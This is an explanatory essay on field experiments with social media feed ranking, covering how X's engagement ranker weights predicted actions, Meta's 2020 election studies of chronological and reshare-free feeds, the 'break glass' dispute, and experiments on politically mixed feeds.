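# What field experiments on social media feed ranking show about AI systems that decide what people see

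## How feeds are ranked and how the ranking is tested

A feed is the stream of posts that a social media platform shows a user. On Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) and most other large platforms, software called a ranking algorithm, or ranker, chooses which posts go into the feed and in what order. Since 2020, researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of real users to different rankings, with or without a platform's help, and measured changes in the users' feeds, behaviour and political views. Rankers are AI systems that already select what billions of people read, so these experiments give some of the most direct evidence on the effects of leaving that selection to software.

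### How an engagement ranker works

Most rankers are designed to increase engagement, meaning the actions a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method as recommending the items the software predicts will draw the most views, clicks and watch time. X is a convenient example because it has published more detail about its version than most companies.

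When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. It throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots) then takes the user's past activity and estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile and so on. In the notes to its code, X (2026) gives the formula that turns these estimates into one number:

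score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The software multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight for that action and adds up the results. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user seems likely to report ranks lower. The software also makes some adjustments after calculating the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an individual's walk-through of the code, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and the user sees 35 of the 50 posts that remain after ranking.

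The weights are numbers in a configuration file. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the values that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The ranking system multiplies these weights by predicted probabilities, not by counts of past actions, so Hutchinson's reading that one copied link equals 40 likes is mistaken. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. If the model puts the chance of a like at 10% and the chance of a copied link at 0.1%, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the copied link adds only 0.02.

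A feed's order depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, for example, that a ranker must order two posts for a user, a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's complaint about a tax, and that it counts only likes (weight 0.5) and replies.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
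| Tax complaint | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

For the same user and the same posts, the photograph comes first when the reply weight is 1, and the complaint comes first when it is 5. The order flips at exactly 3.5. Changes of this size do occur. The August 2026 code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other.

Platforms also change their ranking weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after Twitter first released its code in 2023. A reply then weighed as much as 27 retweets, according to a reading of the code that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* By August 2026 a reply weighed as much as five retweets. If Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, read the latest release correctly,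 by December the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72. An experiment on "the X algorithm" therefore tests the version in use during the experiment.

A ranker's objective is the quantity it maximizes, which doesn't have to be engagement. A designer can, for example, replace the weighted sum with a language model's rating of how hostile each post is, and put the hostile posts last. Researchers use the term reranking for changing the order or selection of posts after the platform has ranked them.

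A chronological feed needs no predictions. It shows posts from newest to oldest, usually only from accounts the user follows. An algorithmic feed may also include posts from accounts the user does not follow, though X's ranker multiplies those posts' scores by 0.75. Moving from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one can therefore change both the order and the pool of posts, and comparing the two feeds cannot by itself show which change caused an effect. The chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline.

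### Exposure, behaviour and attitudes

The public complaint that "the algorithm polarizes people" can mean at least three things: that the ranker shows users more one-sided or hostile posts (exposure), that users click, share and argue more or stay longer (behaviour), or that users come to think and feel differently about politics (attitudes). Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Reordering a feed changes exposure more or less by definition, but it changes attitudes only if users read the posts and are affected by them, despite all the other influences on their views, such as family, television and habit.

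The data also come from different sources. Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that appeared in their participants' feeds and 84 million actions such as likes and shares, but they had to use surveys, in three rounds, to measure attitudes.

Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and their feelings towards the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. If the same person later answers 74 and 22, their affective polarization has fallen by 3 degrees, to 52.

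Studies differ in which part of this they report, so figures in "degrees" from different papers do not always measure the same quantity. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) asked only about the opposing party, so it would have recorded a warming of 2 degrees in the example. Stray and colleagues used the gap and combined it with questions about social distance, meaning how willing people are to have members of the other party close to them.

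Issue polarization is how far apart partisans stand on policy. If Democrats average 2 and Republicans 5.5 on a seven-point question about gun laws, the distance is 3.5 points. The two kinds of polarization can change separately, because people can come to detest the other side without changing their views on taxes or guns.

### Reading the statistics

People who choose a chronological feed probably differ from people who don't. They may be more interested in news or more suspicious of the platform, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of the feed. Assigning feeds at random avoids this problem because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else. Any later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the feed.

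Some participants switch the setting back or uninstall the software. Dropping them from the analysis would undermine the randomization, because people who give up on a feed probably differ from those who keep it. Researchers therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. It tends to be smaller than the effect on those who did comply. If a chronological feed lowers partisan hostility by 3 degrees in the 70% of people who keep it and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 2.1 degrees.

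The method cannot include people who leave the study altogether. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' software, the results cover only the 9,386 who kept it for a week and answered at least one survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the remaining participants may not be typical of social media users.

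To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers divide effects by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome to begin with. If thermometer gaps have an s.d. of 25 degrees, an effect of 2.5 degrees is 0.1 s.d. For a bell-shaped outcome, a shift of that size moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Every estimate also has some chance error, which a 95% confidence interval expresses as a range. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Piccardi and colleagues estimated one effect at 2.11 degrees, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Because the interval excludes zero, the effect is called "statistically significant" at the usual threshold, but the interval still ranges from a negligible effect to one nearly twice the estimate.

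Before collecting data, researchers can work out the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would have a good chance (by convention 80%) of finding. For two groups of n people each it is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 500 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect is 0.18 standard deviations, and with 5,000 it is 0.06. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people. Surveying people before the experiment also reduces it, because the analysis can then adjust for initial differences. If the answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the detectable effect with 500 people per group falls from 0.18 to about 0.11.

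This is why "no detectable effect" and "no effect" are different findings. Suppose two studies both report a null result, one with an interval from −0.03 to +0.03 s.d. and the other from −0.30 to +0.30. The first is good evidence that any average effect is small, while the second is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences in engagement, but they write that a larger study might find some, though probably small ones. They based their target of at least 1,100 participants on a calculation of the statistical power needed to detect changes.

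The opposite error is to test many outcomes and report only the one that shows an effect. If researchers test ten independent outcomes and there is no true effect, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold is about 40%. Preregistration, in which researchers file their outcomes and methods before they see the results, lets others check for this. These statistics all compare individuals, so they don't measure how one person's feed affects other people.

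### Four ways to run the experiment

The most powerful method is to work with the platform. Its engineers can change the ranker itself, on phones as well as computers, for very large numbers of people, and its logs record what each person saw. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics in this way around the 2020 US election. The drawback is that the researchers depend on the company. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, a comparison of research designs, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note that the platform's staff carry out every change and that outside researchers have no direct access to the systems. The company can refuse a question it dislikes, and nobody else can rerun the study without its consent.

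Researchers can run an experiment without the company's consent if the platform already lets users choose between feeds. They recruit users, pay them to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological setting for some weeks, and survey them before and after. Gauthier and colleagues used this method to switch users of X between the two feeds. The experiment tests the platform's real ranker, and the setting can also apply on participants' phones. But the method can only compare feeds that the platform offers, so it cannot test a new ranking objective. Participants also know which feed they have, and researchers need another tool to find out what it contained.

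A browser extension, a small program that a participant adds to a web browser, gets around the first of these limits. When the participant opens X, Piccardi and colleagues' extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores them. The server returns them in a new order, which delays the feed by about three seconds when it first opens. Most participants (74%) reported no impact on their experience of X, so the answers are less likely to reflect guesses about what the experimenters wanted. Stray and colleagues extended the technique to Facebook and Reddit, taking the top 30 to 50 items each time and reordering, deleting or adding posts.

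An extension cannot reach the mobile apps, where participants may go on seeing the ordinary feed. It also has no access to the platform's full stock of posts, so when Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to a feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. The people who agree to install an extension are not a representative sample of users, and this study took only those who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Those criteria were sensible for detecting an effect, but they make the results a poor guide to the size of the effect in the average user.

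The last method is a substitute app, which participants use in place of the official one. It can run on a phone, and the researchers control everything on the screen. On a closed platform, the app still depends on the posts the company's servers deliver, and a change by the company can break it. This is less of a problem on open platforms such as Bluesky, a network similar to X that runs on a public protocol and lets outsiders build their own apps and rankers. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that independent researchers can now experiment there on the ranking itself. However, the participants are people who use Bluesky, or who will give up a familiar app for an experimental one, so the results may not carry over to Facebook.

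These experiments have produced results that seem to conflict, and researchers interpret them in four main ways. One view is that ranking changes what people see but not what they think. Another is that switching an algorithm on shifts opinions, but switching it off again does not restore them. A third is that the effects depend on what designers set the ranker to optimize, so ranking can raise or lower hostility. The fourth is that experiments on readers don't measure the main effect of ranking, which is on what people post.

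## The case that ranking changes what people see but not what they think

The largest experiments on feed ranking ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people for three months. Participants saw noticeably different posts, and those who got a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but surveys detected no change in how polarized they were. The most direct reading of these results is that ranking strongly affects what people see and how they behave but has little or no effect on their political attitudes.

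### How Meta and the academics worked together

Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced the project in August 2020. Two professors, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, led the academic side and picked 15 other researchers. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described the terms in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta did not pay the academics, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

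Meta recruited participants with an invitation at the top of their feeds. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) consented to answer up to five surveys and share their activity on the platform.

People who accept such an invitation are not typical. Those who kept the standard Facebook feed during the experiments spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user. The researchers therefore weighted their main results so that underrepresented kinds of participants counted for more, based on predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed, days active and other factors. Weighting can correct for differences like these, which Meta records, but not for unmeasured traits, such as willingness to be observed by researchers.

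### A chronological feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each sample saw a chronological feed, while the rest kept the platform's usual ranking. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective and issue polarization, and that it would leave people less informed about the campaign and less active in politics.

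The chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by 11%, according to Andrew Guess, the lead author. Much larger figures have circulated, apparently because people misread a comparison with average users. On Facebook, participants with the standard feed spent 73% more time than the average US user, and participants with the chronological feed spent 37% more. If the average user spends 100 minutes, the two groups spent 173 and 137 minutes, a fall of 21%. Iyer gives the fall as 73%, and press reports that time on Facebook halved may have come from comparing 37 with 73. Some of the lost time went to other apps. Participants with a chronological feed used TikTok 36% more and YouTube 20% more, both of which also rank content.

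The chronological feed also changed which posts people saw. On Facebook, the share of political content rose by 15.2% and the share from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while posts with uncivil language fell by 43%. On Instagram, the two shares rose by 4.8% and 22.1%, and incivility did not fall. Facebook's chronological feed was therefore more civil but less reliable. A likely reason is that a ranker built to predict engagement favours posts that start arguments but also lets the company push down sources that fact-checkers have flagged, while a feed ordered by time does neither.

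These are large percentages of small quantities. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of the average Facebook feed, so a rise of 68.8% brings them to about 4.4%, or fewer than two extra posts in every hundred. Participants also spent a fifth less time on Facebook, so they may have seen fewer political posts even though the political share of their feeds was 15% larger. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time, they saw about 8% fewer political posts.

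The chronological feed hardly changed the partisan balance of what people saw. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the Facebook feed to 48.1%, and cross-cutting sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from pages with mixed audiences took their place. Because both shares fell by about a tenth, participants still saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for every post from the other. The chronological feed was therefore a weak test of the worry that Facebook's ranker feeds people their own side's material.

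Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the campaign or self-reported turnout. They concluded that the findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). They suggested that researchers look harder at causes outside social media, such as partisan media, rising inequality and people's tendency to live among those who vote as they do.

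The sample is large enough to make that wording defensible for effects on individuals over three months. Two equal groups of 11,500 would give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, or about one degree on a thermometer gap with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The real figure depends on how the researchers divided the sample. It also depends on the weighting, which makes estimates less precise, and the earlier surveys, which make them more precise. Still, the researchers would very likely have detected an average effect of several degrees.

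### A feed without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford also led *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which reports an experiment on another sample of about 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, a random part of the sample saw no posts reshared by friends, groups or pages. Posts go viral through resharing, so some critics of social media have proposed restricting it. The researchers expected that removing reshares would reduce polarization, because people would see less inflammatory material, but would also make people less well informed.

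Political content fell by nearly 20% as a share of the feed, and political news by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. The share of posts by friends fell by 10 percentage points, and most of that space went to posts from groups. Participants clicked and reacted less, and clicked less often on links to partisan news sites, but time spent fell by only about 5% and there was no significant move to other platforms. The share of uncivil posts rose, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* noted.

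The rule that produced these changes removed posts because they were reshared, regardless of their quality. Most of the political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares, and Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. For example, if a user's friends reshare 17 news stories from reliable outlets and 3 from unreliable ones, hiding reshares removes all 20, so most of what the user loses is reliable. In the experiment, political news lost a larger part of its audience than untrustworthy sources did, presumably because many untrustworthy sources also reach people directly through pages and groups.

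Participants whose feeds had no reshares did worse at recognizing recent news events. The difference was significant when the researchers counted every participant equally, but they could not distinguish it from zero after weighting the sample to resemble all Facebook users, so the effect on users in general is uncertain. People who volunteer for a study of politics may rely on Facebook for news more than most users do, and so lose more news when reshares are removed, but the weighted result may also differ because that estimate is noisier.

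Polarization did not change detectably, nor did many other attitudes, including trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief in the legitimacy of the election and support for political violence. Participants also judged the accuracy of factual claims about as well as the control group did.

The control group figures are identical in the two Facebook experiments, which suggests that the experiments shared a control group, so their effects on the feed can be compared. Some entries below were calculated by applying a reported percentage change to the reported average.

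| Share of the Facebook feed | Standard ranking | Chronological | No reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% | about 11% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% | about 1.8% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% | higher |
| Time spent, against the average user | +73% | +37% | +64% |

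### How much weight the null results can bear

The fall in news knowledge suggests that the surveys were sensitive enough to detect some effects and that participants did not answer them carelessly. The same people, answering the same questionnaires, gave measurably different answers about recent events but not about the other party. The fall also means that the claim "ranking doesn't change what people think" is too broad, because removing reshares changed what participants knew. The evidence for no effect concerns how they felt about the parties, where they stood on issues and which claims they believed.

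A better objection is that each experiment changed several things at once, and their effects might have cancelled out. Participants in the chronological group saw less incivility, which could have made them warmer towards the other party, but they also saw more politics and more dubious sources, which could have made them colder. The reshare experiment has the same weakness, since its participants saw less untrustworthy content but more incivility.

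Two further experiments from the project make it less likely that effects cancelled out. One cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, which reduced incivility and misinformation together, and also had no measurable effect on attitudes. The other, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), targeted only untrustworthy sources. It cut by about 70% users' exposure to pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. More than 15,000 users took part for three months, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). Their beliefs in false claims, trust in mainstream media and polarization did not change measurably.

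That experiment also bears on the objection that the changes to feeds were too small. The average user saw little content from untrustworthy sources to begin with, so removing 70% of it made little difference to their feed, and a null result for the average user is unsurprising. But exposure was highly concentrated in a minority of users. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked separately at participants who had seen a lot of this content before the study, for whom the reduction was substantial, and found no measurable effects among them either. People who seek out such sources may still find them outside the feed.

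The project's researchers have offered several reasons why such visible changes might not affect attitudes. Politics and partisan news make up a small part of what people see on Facebook, as the table shows, and Facebook is a small part of what they see and hear altogether, so even a large shift in the feed may change their overall information only slightly. Persuasion is also difficult, especially during a bitter presidential campaign, when most people have already taken sides and hear about politics everywhere. Stroud and Tucker acknowledged that the experiments can't show which explanation is right. "What we don't know is why," they said of the null results when the first papers came out. They also suggested that three months may have been too short and that the platforms may already have had their effect over many earlier years.

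How far the results generalize depends on why attitudes held steady. If the reason was that the feed contained so little politics, a ranker that filled it with politics might have an effect. The same experiment might also produce a different result in a quiet year if attitudes held steady because the campaign was so intense. Iyer's summary of the chronological study also lists the American setting among the study's limits.

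The four null results are also weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because all of the experiments used Meta's platforms, in one country, over the same autumn. Anything unusual about that autumn affected all of them.

Participants with chronological feeds still had friends with ranked feeds, and those friends chose what to post and reshare partly based on what Facebook's algorithm had shown them. The algorithm could therefore still affect participants indirectly. It might also change what everyone writes by rewarding certain kinds of post, a possibility that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes as outside the scope of Guess and colleagues' design. The null results therefore don't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

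### The "break glass" changes

The most serious dispute about the chronological-feed experiment is over what its control group saw. Around the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to its ranking, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, counted 63 such changes during the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned them in their paper.

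The omission matters because the experiment used the standard feed as its baseline, and Meta may have temporarily reduced misinformation in that feed during the emergency. Guess and colleagues reported that people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects its users from misinformation, but the difference may partly reflect the emergency changes.

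Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much cleaner the feed was using a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to news articles. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for factual accuracy, and tracked views of both groups over the year around the experiment. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year. Ratings from NewsGuard, which also grades news sites, gave similar results. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes may account for "a considerable portion" of the difference that Guess and colleagues found.

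This is a before-and-after comparison of all users, with no control group, so something other than the ranker could have caused the drop. Bagchi and colleagues say that a surge of election misinformation might have increased their estimate of the fall. They also point out that the periods do not line up exactly and that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by an account with two or more reports against it. The public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

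As a rough correction, suppose that the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment, then without them the chronological feed would have contained about 28% more untrustworthy content than the standard one, instead of 69% more. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before election day. If the changes applied only on the other 51 days, the figure is about 46%. On these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary ranker would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reported.

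Guess and his co-authors replied that the emergency changes limit how far the results generalize but do not invalidate them. They are right in a narrow sense, because the assignment was still random and any difference between the groups is therefore an effect of the feed. But the results are about the ranker Meta was running that autumn, and in public debate people treated them as results about "the Facebook algorithm" in general.

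It is harder to work out how the emergency changes affected the results on attitudes. They widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, which should have made any effect of that content on attitudes easier to find, and Guess and colleagues found none. But if the changes also made the standard feed calmer, they narrowed the gap in inflammatory content. The control group would then have been less polarized than usual, and the experiment could have missed harm that the ordinary ranker does. Bagchi and colleagues' evidence, published as a letter in *Science*, is about exposure, and on attitudes they say only that some of the other results may not replicate. Nobody has shown that the ordinary ranker would have polarized people more, but the claim to "rule out even modest effects" does not apply to a ranker that was not running for much of the experiment.

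Bagchi and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but platforms have no duty to register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was under study could adjust its ranker to look good. They do not accuse Meta of doing this, and a disputed election is enough to explain the emergency measures. In their data, the measures seem to have worked, which is encouraging for those who want to use ranking against misinformation. Meta later withdrew them, and some of its employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

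### How independent the research was

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer, sitting in on the work and reading its documents. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking" and, according to the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, found that Meta had mostly kept its promises. But he also wrote that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

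Wagner called this arrangement "independence by permission". He told Tech Policy Press, in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could not have written these papers without the company. He trusted the results but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations. In Princeton's announcement, Guess instead called the studies "a successful model for collaboration" between academics and company researchers.

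A later dispute concerned who had defined the variables. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the project's academics, rejected a claim that researchers had let industry partners control how they coded their data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that failing to disclose that reliance hinders peer review. They also pointed out that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

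This criticism applies mainly to the results on exposure. Meta's software estimated whether a user or a page leaned left or right, so an error in that software would distort the figures for like-minded and cross-cutting sources. It would not change participants' answers on the feeling thermometer used to measure polarization. The null results on attitudes still depend on Meta having carried out the assignment as agreed and having run a representative ranker. The break-glass changes cast doubt on the second assumption.

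Meta quickly used the findings to defend itself. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who had produced the studies disagreed with Meta's account of them. The word "alone" makes Clegg's sentence hard to refute, since few researchers think that a ranking algorithm could polarize a country by itself. The experiments also tested particular changes over three months, not whether Facebook had contributed to polarization in the United States over its first sixteen years.

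In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger makes a more basic criticism. He accepts that the project is the best-crafted research of its kind, and argues that its quality exposes the limits of the method. The studies give precise estimates, but platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the work, so it is unclear how well the estimates apply to any other time. For example, Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* reported that the project was still producing papers in October 2026 about people who had used Facebook and Instagram six years earlier.

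Munger's argument applies equally to experiments that do find effects, so it is no reason to prefer them. For the changes the academics tested, the evidence that individuals' political attitudes barely moved is about as good as field research gets. But those changes were limited to turning the ranking off, removing one category of post, or ranking some sources lower. None replaced engagement as the ranker's objective, and none selected posts by how hostile they were to the other party.

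## Whether a more politically mixed feed reduces hostility

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether a more politically mixed feed reduces hostility. The usual argument for one is that people on social media are in echo chambers, where they mostly see sources that share their politics. This is said to harden their opinions and their dislike of the other party, so a more mixed feed should soften both. Meta's chronological feed barely changed the partisan balance of what people saw, but other experiments changed it deliberately. One found no effect on attitudes, another found slightly less hostility, and a third found that opposing views pushed Republicans further to the right.

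### How much agreeable content people see

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. Meta's software gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, sources at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

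The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and 23.1% got less than a quarter. The figures were similar for people who used Facebook every day. So most users did not have very one-sided feeds, but only about a third got even a quarter of their feed from cross-cutting sources. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the country, so the fifth with very one-sided feeds amounts to more than 45 million people.

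Little of what these sources posted was about politics. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. A typical like-minded post was therefore something like a family update from a friend who voted the same way.

News was more divided than these figures suggest, because they are based on each source's audience rather than on what it posted. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model trained on experts' ratings to place about a million articles from 2019 on a left-right scale. The articles came from roughly 100 US outlets, and about 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. On Facebook, a Democrat may see the left-wing columnists of the *New York Times* and a Republican its conservative ones, a difference that a measure based on outlets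 would miss. When each article was scored separately, the gap between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 53% larger than outlet averages implied. That gap was 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article.

Most of this gap was already there in the feeds. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that it would have been only 17% smaller if users had clicked at random on the articles they saw. But a feed depends on a user's friends and the pages the user follows, not only on the ranker. The same researchers roughly estimate that friends' sharing alone would produce at least 60% of the difference in what the two sides see. Another paper from the Meta project, which Iyer summarizes, found that pages and groups divided liberals from conservatives much more than friends did, presumably because people choose pages for their politics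 more often than they choose friends for theirs.

The best evidence that ranking itself adds to the divide comes from *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021). Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets on one side or the other. Over the next two weeks, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them, compared with 31 for people offered opposing outlets. Fewer people accepted the opposing outlets, and those offered them may have used Facebook a little less. But Levy attributes the largest part of the difference to Facebook's algorithm, which showed fewer posts from opposing outlets even to people who had subscribed to them. A ranker that predicts engagement can produce this result without any information about politics if people tend to click less on posts from opposing outlets.

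The effect seems to be weaker in ordinary feeds. The news that Levy's control group saw was no more one-sided than the outlets they already subscribed to. Levy suggests this is because people who follow an opposing outlet without being prompted usually want to read it, so the algorithm is less likely to hide its posts. This fits the small drop in like-minded posts when Guess and colleagues turned Facebook's ranking off. Feeds appear to be one-sided mainly because of whom people befriend and what they follow, and somewhat because of ranking.

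### Taking agreeable content away

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether agreeable content hardens attitudes by showing people less of it. Their experiment, also part of the Meta project, included 23,377 Facebook users and ran for the same three months as the chronological-feed experiment. For a random half of the users, Facebook pushed down every post from like-minded friends, pages and groups. This included nonpolitical posts, because even those can reveal which side their author is on. The researchers demoted the posts as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

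The table gives the average participant's daily feed. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the reported shares.

| Posts seen per day | Standard feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) |
| Cross-cutting | about 55 (20.7%) | about 71 (27.9%) |
| Neither | about 68 (25.6%) | about 92 (35.9%) |
| All posts | 267 | 255 |

Participants saw about 51 fewer posts a day from like-minded sources and about 16 more from sources on the other side. Posts from sources that leaned neither way replaced more of the lost posts, since most people follow few accounts from the other side. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, and posts from accounts that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

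Participants spent about as much time on Facebook as before. They engaged less with like-minded sources in total, but they were more likely to like, comment on or share each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting one. A ranker trained on engagement would therefore tend to move the feed back towards its old mix.

The surveys after the election covered eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, issue positions, belief in false claims and respect for election norms. None changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, on how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 s.d. toward more partisan consistency, but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12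 s.d. in either direction on all eight. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant, including those for people whose feeds had been especially one-sided beforehand.

Participants' own reports of what they read and watched outside Facebook show no sign that they made up for the missing posts with more partisan news.

The null result is less surprising given how few political posts were involved. Roughly one in seven posts in participants' standard feeds was political. If the same was true of the posts the change removed, participants saw about seven fewer like-minded political posts a day.

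Nyhan and colleagues note that, for ethical reasons, they reduced agreeable content but did not test increasing it. Increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it calms them. Showing people their own side's arguments less often does little to undo years of hearing them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that reducing agreeable content lowers polarization than against the claim that such content causes polarization. But the researchers found no difference between recent and long-standing Facebook users, which is some evidence that years of earlier use do not explain the null result.

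### Adding opposing views

Two earlier experiments added opposing content to people's feeds, and their results point in different directions.

In October 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the opposing side, but participants did not know this when they signed up. To check that people were reading, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes on the posts, including one question about a picture of an animal that the account had posted and then deleted.

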